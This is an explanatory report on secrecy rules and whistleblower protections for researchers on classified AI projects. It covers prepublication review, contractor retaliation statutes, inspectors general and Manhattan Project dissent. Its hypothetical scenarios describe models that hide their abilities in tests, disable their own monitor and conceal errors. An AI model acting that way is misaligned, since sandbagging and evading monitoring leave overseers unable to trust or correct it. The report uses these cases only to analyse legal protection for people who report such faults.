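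Niemeyer and two other judges accepted in 2021 that review rules can deter people from writing, but upheld them. Niemeyer compared the system to a funnel, in which a wide range of writing goes in and officials remove only the small part that contains secrets. He also held that the plaintiffs waived their right to challenge the review requirement by voluntarily signing their agreements. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in May 2022, according to the Knight Institute's *Edgar v. Haines*.

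A lab employee might question whether she signed voluntarily. If she joined a company that made chatbots, and it later moved her team to classified work, she may have signed to keep her job. None of the five authors claimed to have been coerced, so Niemeyer did not have to decide that point. But she would probably lose, because Snepp had also signed as a condition of his employment, and the Supreme Court treated his agreement as voluntary.

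### Who has to submit their writing?

A cleared employee's duty to submit manuscripts for review comes from agency rules and from agreements other than Standard Form 312, so it depends on which secrets she has seen. To enter an intelligence compartment, she must sign a second agreement, Form 4414, which requires her to submit anything, even fiction, that contains compartmented information or describes related activities.

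Intelligence agencies also apply a common directive from 2024, which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Clarification of Requirement Included in Intelligence Community Directive 711* explains. The directive applies to everyone an intelligence agency has sponsored for access to classified intelligence, including people in industry. A lab employee who doesn't know which agency sponsored her can ask DCSA.

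The Defense Department's rules are less clear for employees of private companies. Its 2024 memo covers people "hired by or for" any part of the department through a contract. A lawyer could argue that this excludes an OpenAI engineer who spends all her time on a Pentagon project, because OpenAI hired her to work for OpenAI. The department's guidance to authors is broader and includes current and former contractors who have had access to its information. The memo was due to expire on November 8, 2026, and the department planned to replace it with updated rules, according to *DoW Issuances*, a publication of the Department of War (a second name the Defense Department adopted in 2025).

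The intelligence directive covers speeches, interviews, social media posts and résumés if they might contain classified intelligence. Agencies aim to answer within 30 business days, or 90 for a book. The Defense Department asks for blog posts 15 business days before publication, technical papers 20 days and books 120 days. It also asks to see written testimony that a person plans to give Congress in a private capacity, if it contains relevant defence information. An author may answer unexpected questions in an interview without prior approval but must still avoid revealing secrets.

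Such delays matter when public debate moves fast. If an intelligence agency had started reviewing David Robinson's essay on OpenAI the day he published it and taken its full 30 business days, the essay would have appeared in mid-November, more than a month after Yoshua Bengio called for resignations.

In its clarification, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence explains that an author does not have to submit something for review if she has a factual basis for thinking that an informed professional would not consider it classified. An article about AI risk that relied only on published government statements could be exempt. But if she judges wrongly, she is responsible for the disclosure. She may also have to judge without full legal advice, because she is not allowed to show a draft that needs review to a lawyer who lacks the right access.

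### How fair is the review?

The CIA's regulation forbids reviewers to refuse permission to publish solely because a text is embarrassing or critical, as Prelogar and colleagues point out. The intelligence directive requires reviews to be free from political bias and bars intelligence agencies from punishing an author for publishing material the agencies had approved. However, authors cannot enforce the directive in court.

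John Bolton's 2020 memoir shows how the review process can go wrong. Bolton had been President Trump's national security adviser, and the book sharply criticized the president. After about four months of review and revision, the career official in charge concluded that it no longer contained classified information. A political appointee then began a second review, and the administration sued to stop publication. The judge declined to block the book because copies had already spread widely, but he thought Bolton had probably put national security at risk by not waiting for written approval.

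The Brennan Center's *The New Intelligence Community Directive on Prepublication Review* (2024) calls the common directive a positive step but argues that flaws in the process still often bar, delay or deter important publications. Part of this harm can't be counted because some articles are never written. Timothy Edgar, the lead plaintiff in the 2019 case, said the review requirement had dissuaded him from writing some pieces.

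### Could she explain why she left?

Suppose a researcher resigns because a secret model hid some of its abilities during testing and her managers deployed it anyway. If the government has publicly acknowledged the project and her part in it, she could probably say that she no longer trusted the project's leaders to handle serious risks. That is an opinion, and it resembles much of what Jacob Coxon wrote when he resigned from Anthropic.

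She could not describe the hidden abilities or the test if those facts were classified. She also could not safely say that the project had no plan for controlling such a model, as Hubinger said of Anthropic, because the state of its safety plans might be classified too.

A former employee might try to say that she left because of a test result she wasn't allowed to discuss. Even that would reveal that the project had produced an alarming result, so she would be wise to submit the statement for review first. If the reviewers approved it, readers would learn that a well-informed person was worried, but they could not tell whether she was right. Her former managers could reply that they had taken every concern seriously, and she could not give the details that would contradict them.

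In the most secret programmes, a former employee may not even be allowed to say that the project exists. Her public explanation for leaving would have to omit her work. A colleague might guess why she left a good job without giving a reason, but the public would see no sign of her objection.

### Secrecy law in the United Kingdom

Google DeepMind is based in London, and its staff there would come under the Official Secrets Act 1989 if they did secret work for the British government. The Act applies whether or not they sign anything. Members of the intelligence services commit an offence if they disclose any information about security or intelligence that they got through their work, and prosecutors don't have to prove that the disclosure did any harm. A minister can extend this rule to someone else by written notice, and that person could be a DeepMind researcher working closely with an intelligence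 agency.

For other contractors' staff, prosecutors must show that a disclosure caused damage or was likely to, for example to the capability of the armed forces. The maximum sentence is two years, compared with ten for a single Espionage Act offence in the United States.

British law has no public-interest defence for these disclosures either. The House of Lords, then the highest court, confirmed this in 2002 in the case of David Shayler, a former MI5 officer who had given documents to a newspaper. The judges reasoned that he could have asked officials for permission to speak and challenged a refusal in court. In 2020 the Law Commission, an official body that advises on legal reform, recommended a public-interest defence, but Parliament did not add one when it rewrote the spying laws in 2023.

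### The four forms of objection, before and after clearance

The table compares two employees of the same American lab, one on commercial work and the other on a classified project.

| Form of objection | Employee without a clearance | Cleared employee |
|---|---|---|
| Arguing inside the organisation | Can share evidence with colleagues, subject to the company's own access rules | Can share classified evidence only with cleared people who need to know it |
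| Refusing work | Can explain the refusal to the whole company, but may lose the job | May lose the job or the assignment, and can give the full reasons to few colleagues. If officials also revoke the clearance, courts will rarely review the merits |
| Leaving | Can resign and use general expertise elsewhere, but not trade secrets | Can resign, but must keep classified knowledge secret for life, even from a new employer |
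| Telling outsiders | Usually risks dismissal or a lawsuit, though the law protects some reports to officials | Can voice opinions, sometimes only after government review. Risks prison for disclosing classified facts outside authorised channels |

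## Which official channels protect a cleared employee who reports a problem?

A cleared employee can lawfully describe a classified danger to certain officials, even if she could go to prison for describing it to a newspaper. Her report is a protected disclosure if the law names the recipient and forbids retaliation for making it. No single statute covers everyone on a classified project, so an employee's rights depend on which agency employs her or whose contract she works on.

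### Five sets of rules

All the rules below cover reports of lawbreaking, serious mismanagement, waste, abuse of authority, and "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". The employee must reasonably believe the problem exists but doesn't have to prove it.

| Her employer | Who may receive her report | Who investigates retaliation | What she can win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Department contractor (10 U.S.C. 4701) | A member of Congress, committee staff, an inspector general, the Government Accountability Office (Congress's auditor), contract officials, law enforcement, a court, or company managers who handle misconduct | The Defense Department's inspector general | Her job back, damages and legal costs, through a jury trial if necessary |
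| Other federal contractor (41 U.S.C. 4712) | The same list, with the contracting agency's own contract officials | The contracting agency's inspector general | The same |
| Intelligence contractor (50 U.S.C. 3234) | The Director of National Intelligence, the head of the contracting agency, their inspectors general, or the congressional intelligence committees and their members | The agency's inspector general, then possibly a panel of others | Corrective action, if the agency's head agrees |
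| Contractor at an Energy Department site (10 CFR Part 708) | An Energy Department official, a member of Congress, another official who oversees the site, or her employer | The department's Office of Hearings and Appeals | Her job back, back pay and legal costs |
| Federal agency | Depends on the agency | The Office of Special Counsel for most staff, an inspector general for intelligence staff | Depends on the agency |

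The Defense Department rules in the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* give an employee three years to complain of retaliation. The inspector general then has 180 days to investigate, or up to 360 if she agrees to an extension, and the head of the agency has 30 more to decide on a remedy. She can sue the company in federal court if the agency denies her a remedy, or if it issues no order within 210 days of her complaint and the investigation wasn't extended. The company can't make her sign these rights away.

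The company also can't excuse retaliation by saying that an official asked for it, unless the official had authority to order it and the order left the company no choice. If an Army officer merely hinted that a researcher was a nuisance, the lab would still break the law by firing her for her report.

The U.S. Code's *Title 41—Public Contracts* gives nearly the same protection to contractors of other agencies, such as the Commerce Department. It adds no right to disclose classified information, so a cleared employee must still report by a secure method to someone authorized to see the material. For example, a senator is on the list of recipients, but the aide who opens the senator's mail may not have a clearance.

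Both laws exclude intelligence work, including work for the NSA, which is an intelligence agency within the Defense Department. A red-teamer who tests a model for the Army could take a retaliation case to a jury, but a colleague who runs the same test for the NSA could not use either law. The exclusion also covers reports about an intelligence agency's activities if the employee's company has any intelligence contract, even if the employee learned of those activities on other work. An employee in a compartmented programme may not know who the final customer is, and so may not know which law protects her.

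Congress gave intelligence contractors their own protection against retaliation in January 2018. The text in *Selected Excerpts*, a collection from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), forbids retaliatory dismissals, transfers, pay cuts and any other significant change in duties. It would therefore bar a manager from quietly moving a researcher off a project because of her report. But the 2018 list of people who could receive a protected report left out her own managers and most members of Congress.

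The Energy Department's rules could matter if the Genesis Mission brings more frontier AI work into the national laboratories. These rules, set out in the eCFR's *DOE Contractor Employee Protection Program*, are the only contractor rules in the table that protect a refusal to work. An employee may refuse a task if she believes it would break a federal health or safety law or if it gives her a reasonable fear of serious injury to herself, her colleagues or the public. She must first ask her employer to remove the danger and must report it within 30 days of refusing. A researcher could use this rule if her managers told her to connect an unreliable model to laboratory equipment that handled a dangerous virus.

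If she files a retaliation complaint, her employer will receive a copy with her name on it. If everyone uses the full time allowed, she will wait about nine months for a first decision, and the department can extend its deadlines. To win, she must show that her report or refusal contributed to the retaliation. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. If she improperly disclosed classified information while making her report, she can't use the procedure.

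A single government project might make researchers federal employees. Most federal employees can report retaliation to the Office of Special Counsel, an independent agency that can take their case to the Merit Systems Protection Board. The law also protects them if they tell the press about a danger, as long as the information isn't classified. Intelligence staff have the narrower protection in section 3234. They can still report ordinary mismanagement, whereas contractors must show that the mismanagement was "gross".

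The FBI has separate rules, which Jill Fields, a former FBI intelligence analyst, used in October 2026 to report to the senior Republican and Democrat on a Senate subcommittee. According to Government Accountability Project's *Protected Whistleblower Disclosure of Jill Fields* (2026), written by her lawyers, officials had ordered investigations of people solely for protesting lawfully. She had already raised the matter inside the FBI and says that retaliation forced her out. The public can read her reasons because the disclosure is on a senator's website, but a researcher reporting on a classified model could not expect their reasons to be made public.

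An employee whose company only lends a model to the NSA for voluntary testing may fall outside all five sets of rules, because the loan may not make the company a contractor. The inspector general who works across the intelligence agencies can accept a complaint from "any person", but that does not guarantee her protection from punishment by her employer. She might have to rely on California's SB 53.

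### Retaliation through the clearance

An agency can end a researcher's career by revoking her security clearance, without asking her employer to fire her. A separate law, 50 U.S.C. 3341(j), forbids officials to revoke a clearance, or threaten to, in retaliation for a lawful report. It has covered contractors' staff at every agency since 2018.

The protected recipients differ slightly from those in the employment laws. The 2018 text protects reports to the Director of National Intelligence, the head of the agency, an inspector general, or someone they designate. It also protects reports that follow a special procedure for reaching Congress. A federal guide, *Whistleblower Protections for Employees With Security Clearances*, adds other recipients, including any member of Congress and company managers, and its list matches the one for ordinary contractors. An employee who wants to protect both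 her job and her clearance would be safest starting with an inspector general, because inspectors general are on every list.

The review procedure comes from Presidential Policy Directive 19, which President Obama signed in 2012. The agency's inspector general examines the complaint and recommends a remedy. The agency head must consider the recommendation but can reject it, as the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protections In Brief* (2018) explains. The employee then has 60 days to ask the intelligence community's inspector general for an outside review.

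A cleared employee has no right to an external review of her case. If the Intelligence Community Inspector General grants one, three inspector general offices with no stake in the case have 270 days to decide, according to ODNI's *What Are My IC Protections?*. The agency can still reject their recommendation.

Congress wrote these protections into law in 2014 but left the final decision to the executive branch, although it could have let employees enforce them in court despite *Egan*. Suppose the Army revoked a researcher's clearance because of her report, and her lab then dismissed her because she could no longer do her job. A jury probably could not decide whether the Army had retaliated against her, though it could consider whether the lab had done so.

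### "Urgent concerns" and Congress

Employees and contractors of intelligence agencies can also send a complaint to Congress through an inspector general. *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protections* (DeVine, 2019) describes this procedure, which Congress created in 1998. The complaint must raise an "urgent concern", which can be a serious problem, abuse, breach of law or deficiency in an intelligence activity involving classified information. A false statement to Congress or a reprisal for an earlier complaint can also qualify. Differences of opinion on public policy do not.

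The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint is credible. If the inspector general finds it credible, the agency's head has seven days to pass it to the congressional intelligence committees. If not, or if the inspector general reports it inaccurately, the employee may go to the committees directly, but must first give notice and follow the agency's instructions on protecting secrets. No court can review how the agency handles the complaint.

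In August 2019 an intelligence employee used this route to complain that President Trump had pressed Ukraine's president to investigate Joe Biden. Michael Atkinson, then the intelligence community's inspector general, found the complaint credible and urgent. Joseph Maguire, the acting Director of National Intelligence, did not send it to Congress within seven days. He consulted the Justice Department, whose lawyers argued that the president's conduct was not an intelligence activity under the director's authority, so Maguire had no duty to forward the complaint.

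Atkinson told the committees that the complaint existed but did not describe it. The administration released it in late September under public pressure, and the House impeached Trump that December. DeVine, writing during the dispute, pointed out that the law let the inspector general judge whether a complaint was credible but did not specify who decided whether it was urgent.

In *DNI Tulsi Gabbard Exposes Conspiracy Used by Congress to Impeach President Trump* (2026), ODNI accused Atkinson of relying on second-hand information and biased witnesses. Even if that criticism is right, the 2019 legal argument remains a problem for AI staff. If the White House overruled a lab's safety tests, lawyers could again argue that the decision was not an intelligence activity.

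A complaint from 2025 took much longer to reach Congress. Whistleblower Aid (2026) says the employee it represents first filed a one-page complaint in mid-April. The complaint alleged that, for political purposes, officials had restricted a highly classified intelligence report and an agency's lawyers had failed to report a possible crime. The first allegation concerned Tulsi Gabbard, then the Director of National Intelligence.

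In June, Tamara Johnson, a career official and the acting inspector general, found the allegation about Gabbard not credible and could not assess the one about the lawyers. The employee then had the right to approach the committees directly, and on June 6 asked Gabbard's office for the security instructions. The complaint reached a small group of congressional leaders only on February 2, 2026. A letter from the Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026) relays Gabbard's explanation that her acting general counsel had never told her the instructions were outstanding. The employee still didn't have them three weeks later, according to the letter.

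Secrecy may explain some of the delay. KRDO reports that Johnson's successor, Christopher Fox, called the underlying intelligence report the most sensitive his office had ever received in an urgent-concern complaint. But Fox had been a senior adviser to Gabbard before becoming inspector general. He told lawmakers that he would not have treated the complaint as urgent, and Newsday (2026) notes that it would then never have reached them. The law's 14-day and seven-day limits did not help the employee, because the procedure, as DeVine describes it, has no deadline for giving the security instructions.

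### A model that is unsafe but legal

Suppose a cleared researcher at a lab with an Army contract thinks a model is unsafe, but nobody has broken the law. The contractor statutes cover this situation, without SB 53's limits on job role and number of casualties. She has to show that she reasonably believes the danger is substantial and specific. These invented examples show several ways she could describe her worry.

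| What she reports | How the law would probably treat it |
|---|---|
| In 4 of 20 tests the model switched off its own monitor, and next month it will manage the power supply of a military hospital | Protected. She can identify the fault, the people at risk and the date |
| The model hides some of its abilities in tests, but she doesn't know what harm could follow | Uncertain. The harm might be enormous, but she can't yet say how it would happen |
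| Managers left the failed tests out of their report to the Army | Probably protected, as a breach of contract rules or gross mismanagement |
| The Army should not use models this powerful | Not protected, because this is a disagreement about policy |

A federal employee's case suggests how a court might judge the uncertain claim. In 2003 Teresa Chambers, the chief of the U.S. Park Police, told *The Washington Post* that she had too few officers to keep parks and a busy parkway safe. The government fired her. A federal appeals court held in 2010 that judges should consider how likely, how soon and how serious the harm would be. The Merit Systems Protection Board ordered her reinstatement the next year. The law she relied on used the same phrase, "substantial and specific danger", and it protected a warning that her superiors might have called a complaint about budgets.

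Chambers could point to particular roads and numbers of officers. A researcher who fears that a hidden ability will eventually let a model escape human control has a harder case, because the harm is severe but its date and likelihood are unknown. Evan Hubinger's public estimate of the risk of extinction describes a substantial danger but doesn't, on its own, identify a specific one.

Managers could also say she simply reads the test results differently. DeVine writes that the intelligence whistleblower laws cover differences over policy, strategy or analysis only if the employee has a reasonable concern about legality. That would be a serious obstacle in AI safety, where experts often disagree about what a test proves. She would do better to report a narrow fact, such as how many times the model disabled its monitor, than to ask an investigator to accept her forecast.

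The phrase "public health or safety" creates another gap. If she reports that a foreign government could easily steal the model, she is describing a danger to national security, which the contractor statutes do not list but the pending AI Whistleblower Protection Act would. Until Congress passes that act, she might have to argue that thieves could use the model to attack the public, or point to a security rule the company has broken.

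If she did the same work for the NSA, the urgent-concern procedure might suit her better than a claim about public danger. A serious deficiency in an intelligence activity can qualify as an urgent concern even if it breaks no law and doesn't endanger the public. A model that hid its errors while sorting intercepted messages could be such a deficiency, though an inspector general might still call her concern a policy disagreement.

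Even if the law protects an employee's job after she reports a danger, her report may not change anything about the model. The contractor statutes require an inspector general to investigate a retaliation complaint unless it is frivolous, fails to allege a violation or repeats an earlier case, but they do not require him to investigate the danger she reported. He could decide that he lacked the staff to test a frontier model, and the Army could keep using it.

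### More rights than an uncleared colleague

On paper, a cleared employee working on a defence contract can have better protection than a colleague who builds the lab's commercial chatbot and relies on SB 53. The contractor statutes cover subcontractors' staff, provide for a court hearing, and let an employee report a problem to any member of Congress without first persuading her managers.

An inspector general can also check a secret claim, because a cleared employee can show him the classified test report. A journalist who gets a warning without the technical evidence must decide whether to take the employee's word for it. If the inspector general agrees with the employee, officials will find the warning harder to dismiss than an anonymous quotation in a newspaper.

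But these rights come with the government contract, whether or not the work is classified. An engineer on an unclassified Army contract can use the same statute and can also describe much of the problem in public, which a cleared researcher who gets no answer can't do. The government can also ask a judge to exclude evidence that would reveal military secrets, so she may be unable to prove retaliation even if she has the right to a jury.

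### Inspectors general since January 2025

Every route involves an inspector general, whom the president can fire. On January 24, 2025, President Trump fired 17 inspectors general. *Undoing Accountability*, Pasternak's report for the advocacy group Public Citizen, counts at least four more dismissals by March 2026. The law requires the president to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons before firing one. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes found that Trump had broken this law, but she refused to reinstate eight inspectors general.

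Trump fired Robert Storch, the Defense Department's inspector general, among others (McBrien, Dorgelo and colleagues, 2025, *Trump Admin Attacks on Inspectors General with Cristin Dorgelo and Rob Storch*). Storch's former office would investigate retaliation against staff on most military AI contracts. By Pasternak's count, the office shrank from 1,874 people in 2024 to 1,616 in 2026.

The Partnership for Public Service's *Oversight diminished* (2026) found a similar decline across the Cabinet departments. By the end of May 2026, the average inspector general's office had 19 percent fewer staff than in December 2024. In the six months to March 2026, these offices issued 25 percent fewer investigative reports than their average for 2020 to 2024. The three offices with the largest staff cuts also had the largest drops in reports. These figures cover all kinds of investigations, so they don't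 show how often employees who complain of retaliation win.

The offices' independence is harder to measure. Pasternak cites the news site Government Executive's finding that six of the eight inspectors general Trump had appointed since January 2025 had earlier held political or policy posts in his administrations. An AI researcher deciding whether to risk her career can't know in advance whether such an appointee would investigate honestly, and she may judge the office by its leader's earlier post.

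Some of the weaknesses are older. The Government Accountability Office's (GAO) *Inspectors General Integrity Committee* (2026) reports that the committee that examines complaints about inspectors general received 16,245 complaints between October 2020 and March 2025, opened 460 cases and completed 15 investigations. Many of the complaints may have had no merit. *Inspector general group would be axed under new House GOP bill* (Newhouse, 2026) describes how House Republicans have used GAO's criticism of the committee to support a bill that would abolish its parent council. In late 2025 the administration withheld the council's money, and the council warned that 28 inspectors general could lose their websites, including the online forms for anonymous complaints.

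Staff left these offices even though, as the Partnership for Public Service notes, Congress has on average declined to cut the offices' funding since fiscal year 2024, despite the administration's repeated requests.

### When the agency's leaders are the problem

The official channels work best when a lab or a middle manager has done something that senior officials would want to know about. If a lab had hidden failed tests from the Army, for example, the Army would have good reason to welcome the report and protect the person who made it.

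A complaint about an agency's senior officials is different because the head of the agency decides what to do about an inspector general's findings on retaliation. The head also decides for himself whether he has a conflict of interest over an urgent-concern complaint. If he does, he can return the complaint to the inspector general, who sends it to the Director of National Intelligence or the defence secretary.

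In an AI project run by the intelligence agencies, many of these powers would belong to Jay Clayton as Director of National Intelligence. If a contractor's researcher complained that Clayton's superintelligence task force had pushed an unsafe model into use, Clayton could stop the intelligence community's inspector general from investigating, provided he decided that this was necessary to protect vital national security interests. If the inspector general found the complaint not credible, the researcher would need instructions from Clayton's office on how to contact Congress securely before taking the complaint there herself.

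Clayton would have to explain a halted investigation to the intelligence committees within seven days, but their response might depend on politics. Republican leaders accepted Gabbard's account of the 2025 complaint, while the senior Democrats on the committees accused her of obstruction. The Democrats will have more power to press such complaints in the new Congress.

The senior member of either party on each committee can already demand any report that the intelligence community's inspector general has completed. That power would not have helped with the 2025 complaint. According to CBS News, Fox said his office had closed it that June and taken no further investigative steps.

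## What became of insiders' objections in earlier secret programmes?

Outsiders can't yet judge the 2025 complaint about Tulsi Gabbard because much of the evidence behind it is still secret. Older cases are easier to assess because historians can read the Manhattan Project's declassified files, and several officials who clashed over surveillance after September 11, 2001 have since testified or written memoirs. Insiders in these programmes argued with their superiors, resigned, complained through official channels and leaked. Most did not change the decision they opposed, but in 2004 a handful of senior officials forced a change to a secret programme within weeks, without telling the public.

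### Joseph Rotblat leaves Los Alamos

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the British team at Los Alamos in January 1944 because he feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. That March he heard General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, say over dinner that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union, then an American ally. In October James Chadwick, the head of the British team, told him of intelligence that the Germans were not working on a bomb, and he decided to leave. Most of his colleagues did not have that intelligence, as he recalled in *Joseph Rotblat's Interview* (Sherwin and Rotblat, 1989).

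To leave, Rotblat needed a release from the laboratory's intelligence staff, who had compiled a thick file accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the bomb's secrets. He had broken a security rule by meeting someone in Santa Fe, though with Chadwick's permission. He showed that many of the details in the file were invented, and the intelligence chief conceded that the file was worthless, but still forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving. *Rotblat Account* says they agreed on the cover story that he was worried about his wife in Poland. His colleagues gave him a farewell party, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

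The project continued after the physicist Rotblat left. Other scientists had also joined out of fear of Germany, and they might have learned from him that this reason no longer applied. It is hard to know how many would have followed him. He thought most were content to let others decide how to use their work. Some of those with doubts wanted to see whether the bomb would work, some hoped it would save American lives, and some feared for their careers. Holdren, in *Retrospective*, calls Rotblat the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds.

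### The Franck Report

On June 1, 1945, the Interim Committee, which advised the government on the bomb, recommended using it against Japan as soon as possible and without warning. Seven scientists at the project's Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, led by the physicist James Franck, responded with a report arguing against this policy.

In *The Franck Report, June 11, 1945*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) proposed demonstrating the bomb to representatives of other nations in a desert or on a barren island. They argued that a surprise attack would make it much harder to win other countries' trust for an agreement to control nuclear weapons. They also expected secrecy to protect the American lead for only a few years, perhaps three or four. The Soviet Union, helped by its spies, tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

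The report was marked Secret and carried a warning about the Espionage Act, so its authors could lawfully show it to very few people. Franck took it to Washington on June 12 to give to Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War. An aide told him, falsely, that Stimson was out of town, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017). Franck gave the report to an assistant instead, and it is uncertain whether Stimson ever saw it.

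Arthur Compton, the physicist who oversaw the Chicago laboratory, attached a note to the Franck Report objecting that it left out the lives the bomb might save. The objection was serious, but Franck's group had no chance to answer it in front of the people making the decision. On June 16 a panel of four senior scientists, including Compton and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, advised that they saw no acceptable alternative to military use. Officials could therefore say that they had consulted scientists. Eugene Rabinowitch, the report's main author, later remembered feeling surrounded by "a kind of soundproof wall".

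In January 1946 Rabinowitch asked the Army to declassify the Franck Report. The Army agreed but made him cut or change several passages. In *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2012) compares the original and censored versions. Some cuts concerned thorium, a possible nuclear fuel, but others were purely political. The censor removed a warning that a surprise attack might destroy all chance of an international agreement. He also blacked out a sentence that Wellerstein could not read until he found an original copy in 2014. As far as Wellerstein could make out, the authors had feared that other nations would "regard us as a nascent Germany". The public first read the report, without that sentence, in May 1946, nine months after the war ended.

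### Szilard's petition

Leo Szilard, a physicist who had helped write the Franck Report, then tried to show how many of his colleagues objected. In *Szilard Petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945* (Szilard, 1945), he asked them to go on record even if the president ignored them. He argued that only the people working on the bomb could form an opinion, since the public did not know about it.

Leo Szilard's first draft of his petition opposed using the atomic bomb in almost any circumstances. After colleagues criticised it, he wrote a more moderate version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945). It asked President Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had knowingly refused them. Even then, it asked him to weigh the moral responsibilities before deciding. Szilard and 69 others at the Chicago laboratory signed it, including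 division directors, research assistants and a technician.

Secrecy limited how many people signed Leo Szilard's petition on the use of the atomic bomb. Many Manhattan Project workers did not know they were building a bomb, so they could not have an opinion on its use. At Oak Ridge, a project site in Tennessee, dozens signed before the military stopped the petition from circulating. Military officers said it was a security risk because it implied that a usable bomb existed, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016). At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer persuaded the physicist Edward Teller not to circulate the petition, arguing that scientists should not meddle in politics.

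Some staff at Oak Ridge drew up a counter-petition to Szilard's, arguing that the bomb should be used at once if it could save even a handful of American lives. They also complained that his petition had endangered the project's security.

Szilard's colleagues persuaded him to send the petition through official channels, and on July 19 he gave it to Compton. Compton passed it to Colonel Kenneth Nichols, who ran the project's day-to-day operations, and Nichols passed it to Groves. The petition reached Stimson's office on August 1, while Truman was still abroad and five days before the United States bombed Hiroshima. Stimson's assistant put it in a secret file.

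In *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb*, Gest, who had signed at Oak Ridge, reconstructed the petition's route from the archives. He found about 150 signatures on three versions. According to a 1946 War Department memo, officials did not forward the petition because they considered the matter settled and thought the scientists had already had an adequate chance to express their views through a panel of four scientists. But Compton, a member of that panel, had criticised the Franck Report, and Oppenheimer, another member, had discouraged the petition.

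Truman might well have used the bomb even if he had read the petition. Gest thought the project had too much momentum to stop, and Szilard himself did not expect to change the outcome. Still, sending the petition through the official channel put it under the control of Groves, whose plans it opposed.

### How officers presented the Chicago poll

Compton also ordered a secret poll of the Chicago scientists in July. Section chiefs showed the questions to selected members of their groups, one at a time, and each person put the number of their preferred option in an envelope. Daniels (1945), in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, reported 150 votes to Compton. About two-thirds of the academic staff in the sections he polled took part.

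| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in the way most likely to end the war quickly with the fewest losses among American forces | 23 | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then offer another chance to surrender before using the bomb fully | 69 | 46% |
| Demonstrate it in the United States in front of Japanese representatives, then offer a chance to surrender | 39 | 26% |
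| Demonstrate it publicly but do not use it as a weapon | 16 | 11% |
| Keep it as secret as possible and do not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

Nichols quoted the first two results to Groves as evidence that the scientists generally supported the existing plans. In his memoirs he added them together and wrote that 61 percent favoured using the bomb against Japan in a military setting. But the second group wanted a demonstration followed by a chance to surrender, and the plan included neither. Adding the second, third and fourth options gives 83 percent who wanted some kind of demonstration first. The phrase "military demonstration" was vague, and some who chose it may have imagined an attack on a military base. Because the results were secret, the scientists couldn't explain what they meant and correct Nichols, as they could have in an open debate.

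### Keeping the petition secret after the war

After the atomic bombings of Japan, Szilard tried to publish his petition. On August 11 he told the Army that he would treat it as unclassified unless someone identified a military secret in it, and he later offered it to the journal *Science*. The Army demanded that he classify it as Secret again. In a separate letter, Nichols warned him that the Espionage Act still applied and that "loose talk and speculation" endangered the nation.

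The Army told Szilard that publishing the petition would also breach his employment contract with the University of Chicago. The Army's definition of "Secret" included information that might damage the prestige of a government activity. An officer guessed that Groves was worried readers would learn of dissension in the project. Szilard withdrew the petition from *Science*, and according to Gest the government did not declassify it until 1958.

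Groves had been looking for a way to punish Szilard since at least July 4, when he wrote to Winston Churchill's science adviser to ask about one of Szilard's meetings (Groves, 1945). He found nothing he could use. Most of the petition's signers lacked the fame that protected Szilard. The Army later drew up lists that divided them into "Important" and "Not Important" and often recorded when they had left the project. Gene Dannen, who published the petition online, infers that the Army used the lists for retaliation. Few signers continued in weapons work after the war. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History notes that some could not get clearances. Others no longer wanted to build weapons.

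### The open campaign over the May-Johnson bill

Many of the same scientists had much more success that autumn. On October 3, 1945, Truman urged Congress to pass the May-Johnson bill, which would have created a powerful commission to control atomic research. Scientists at Chicago and Oak Ridge thought the bill would keep the military in charge. They also objected to its penalties for security violations, which were up to $100,000 in fines and ten years in prison, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*.

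The bill's House sponsor at first allowed one day of hearings, on October 9, with witnesses close to the War Department. Scientists travelled to Washington, lobbied members of Congress and formed what became the Federation of American Scientists. They won support from the League of Women Voters, a national federation of labour unions and other groups. The House committee held another hearing on October 18, and Szilard testified.

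The scientists also criticised secrecy itself. The National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* quotes their warning that security rules could make the new commission "virtually immune from outside criticism or review". TIME's *The Atomic Age* reported that some were angry enough to consider breaking the Army's security rules to force a showdown.

Truman withdrew his support for the bill. Senator Brien McMahon then held lengthy hearings and introduced a new bill that put civilians in charge. In a letter released in February 1946, Truman (1946) praised McMahon's hearings for helping the public understand the issues. He signed the new bill on August 1.

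The scientists' campaign put civilians in control, but the people working for them faced stricter secrecy rules than the scientists had wanted. *Liminal 1946* (2013), a post on Wellerstein's history blog Restricted Data, describes how Congress made the McMahon bill harsher during its passage. Congress added the Restricted Data rule and FBI investigations of all employees with access to such data, and raised the maximum penalty for misuse or espionage to death.

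Between July and October, the bomb became public, but the war also ended, so delay would do much less harm, and Congress was considering a law and could take evidence from anyone. Even so, the scientists could not have lobbied Congress about the future of atomic energy while most of its members did not know the bomb existed. Once the bomb was public, they could discuss who should control it without revealing how it worked.

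### Oppenheimer's clearance

After the war, Oppenheimer chaired the committee of scientists that advised the new Atomic Energy Commission. In October 1949 the committee unanimously advised against a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, which would be far more powerful than the atomic bomb. Its members knew the technical problems as well as anyone, but their report was secret and they could not take their case to the public. Three months later, Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to go ahead.

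The Atomic Energy Commission suspended J. Robert Oppenheimer's security clearance in December 1953. The charges included past links with Communists and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. He had also given security officers a false account of an approach that might have led to spying for the Soviet Union. After a closed hearing, a three-member panel found him loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. The commissioners agreed, four to one, in June 1954, a day before the clearance was due to expire.

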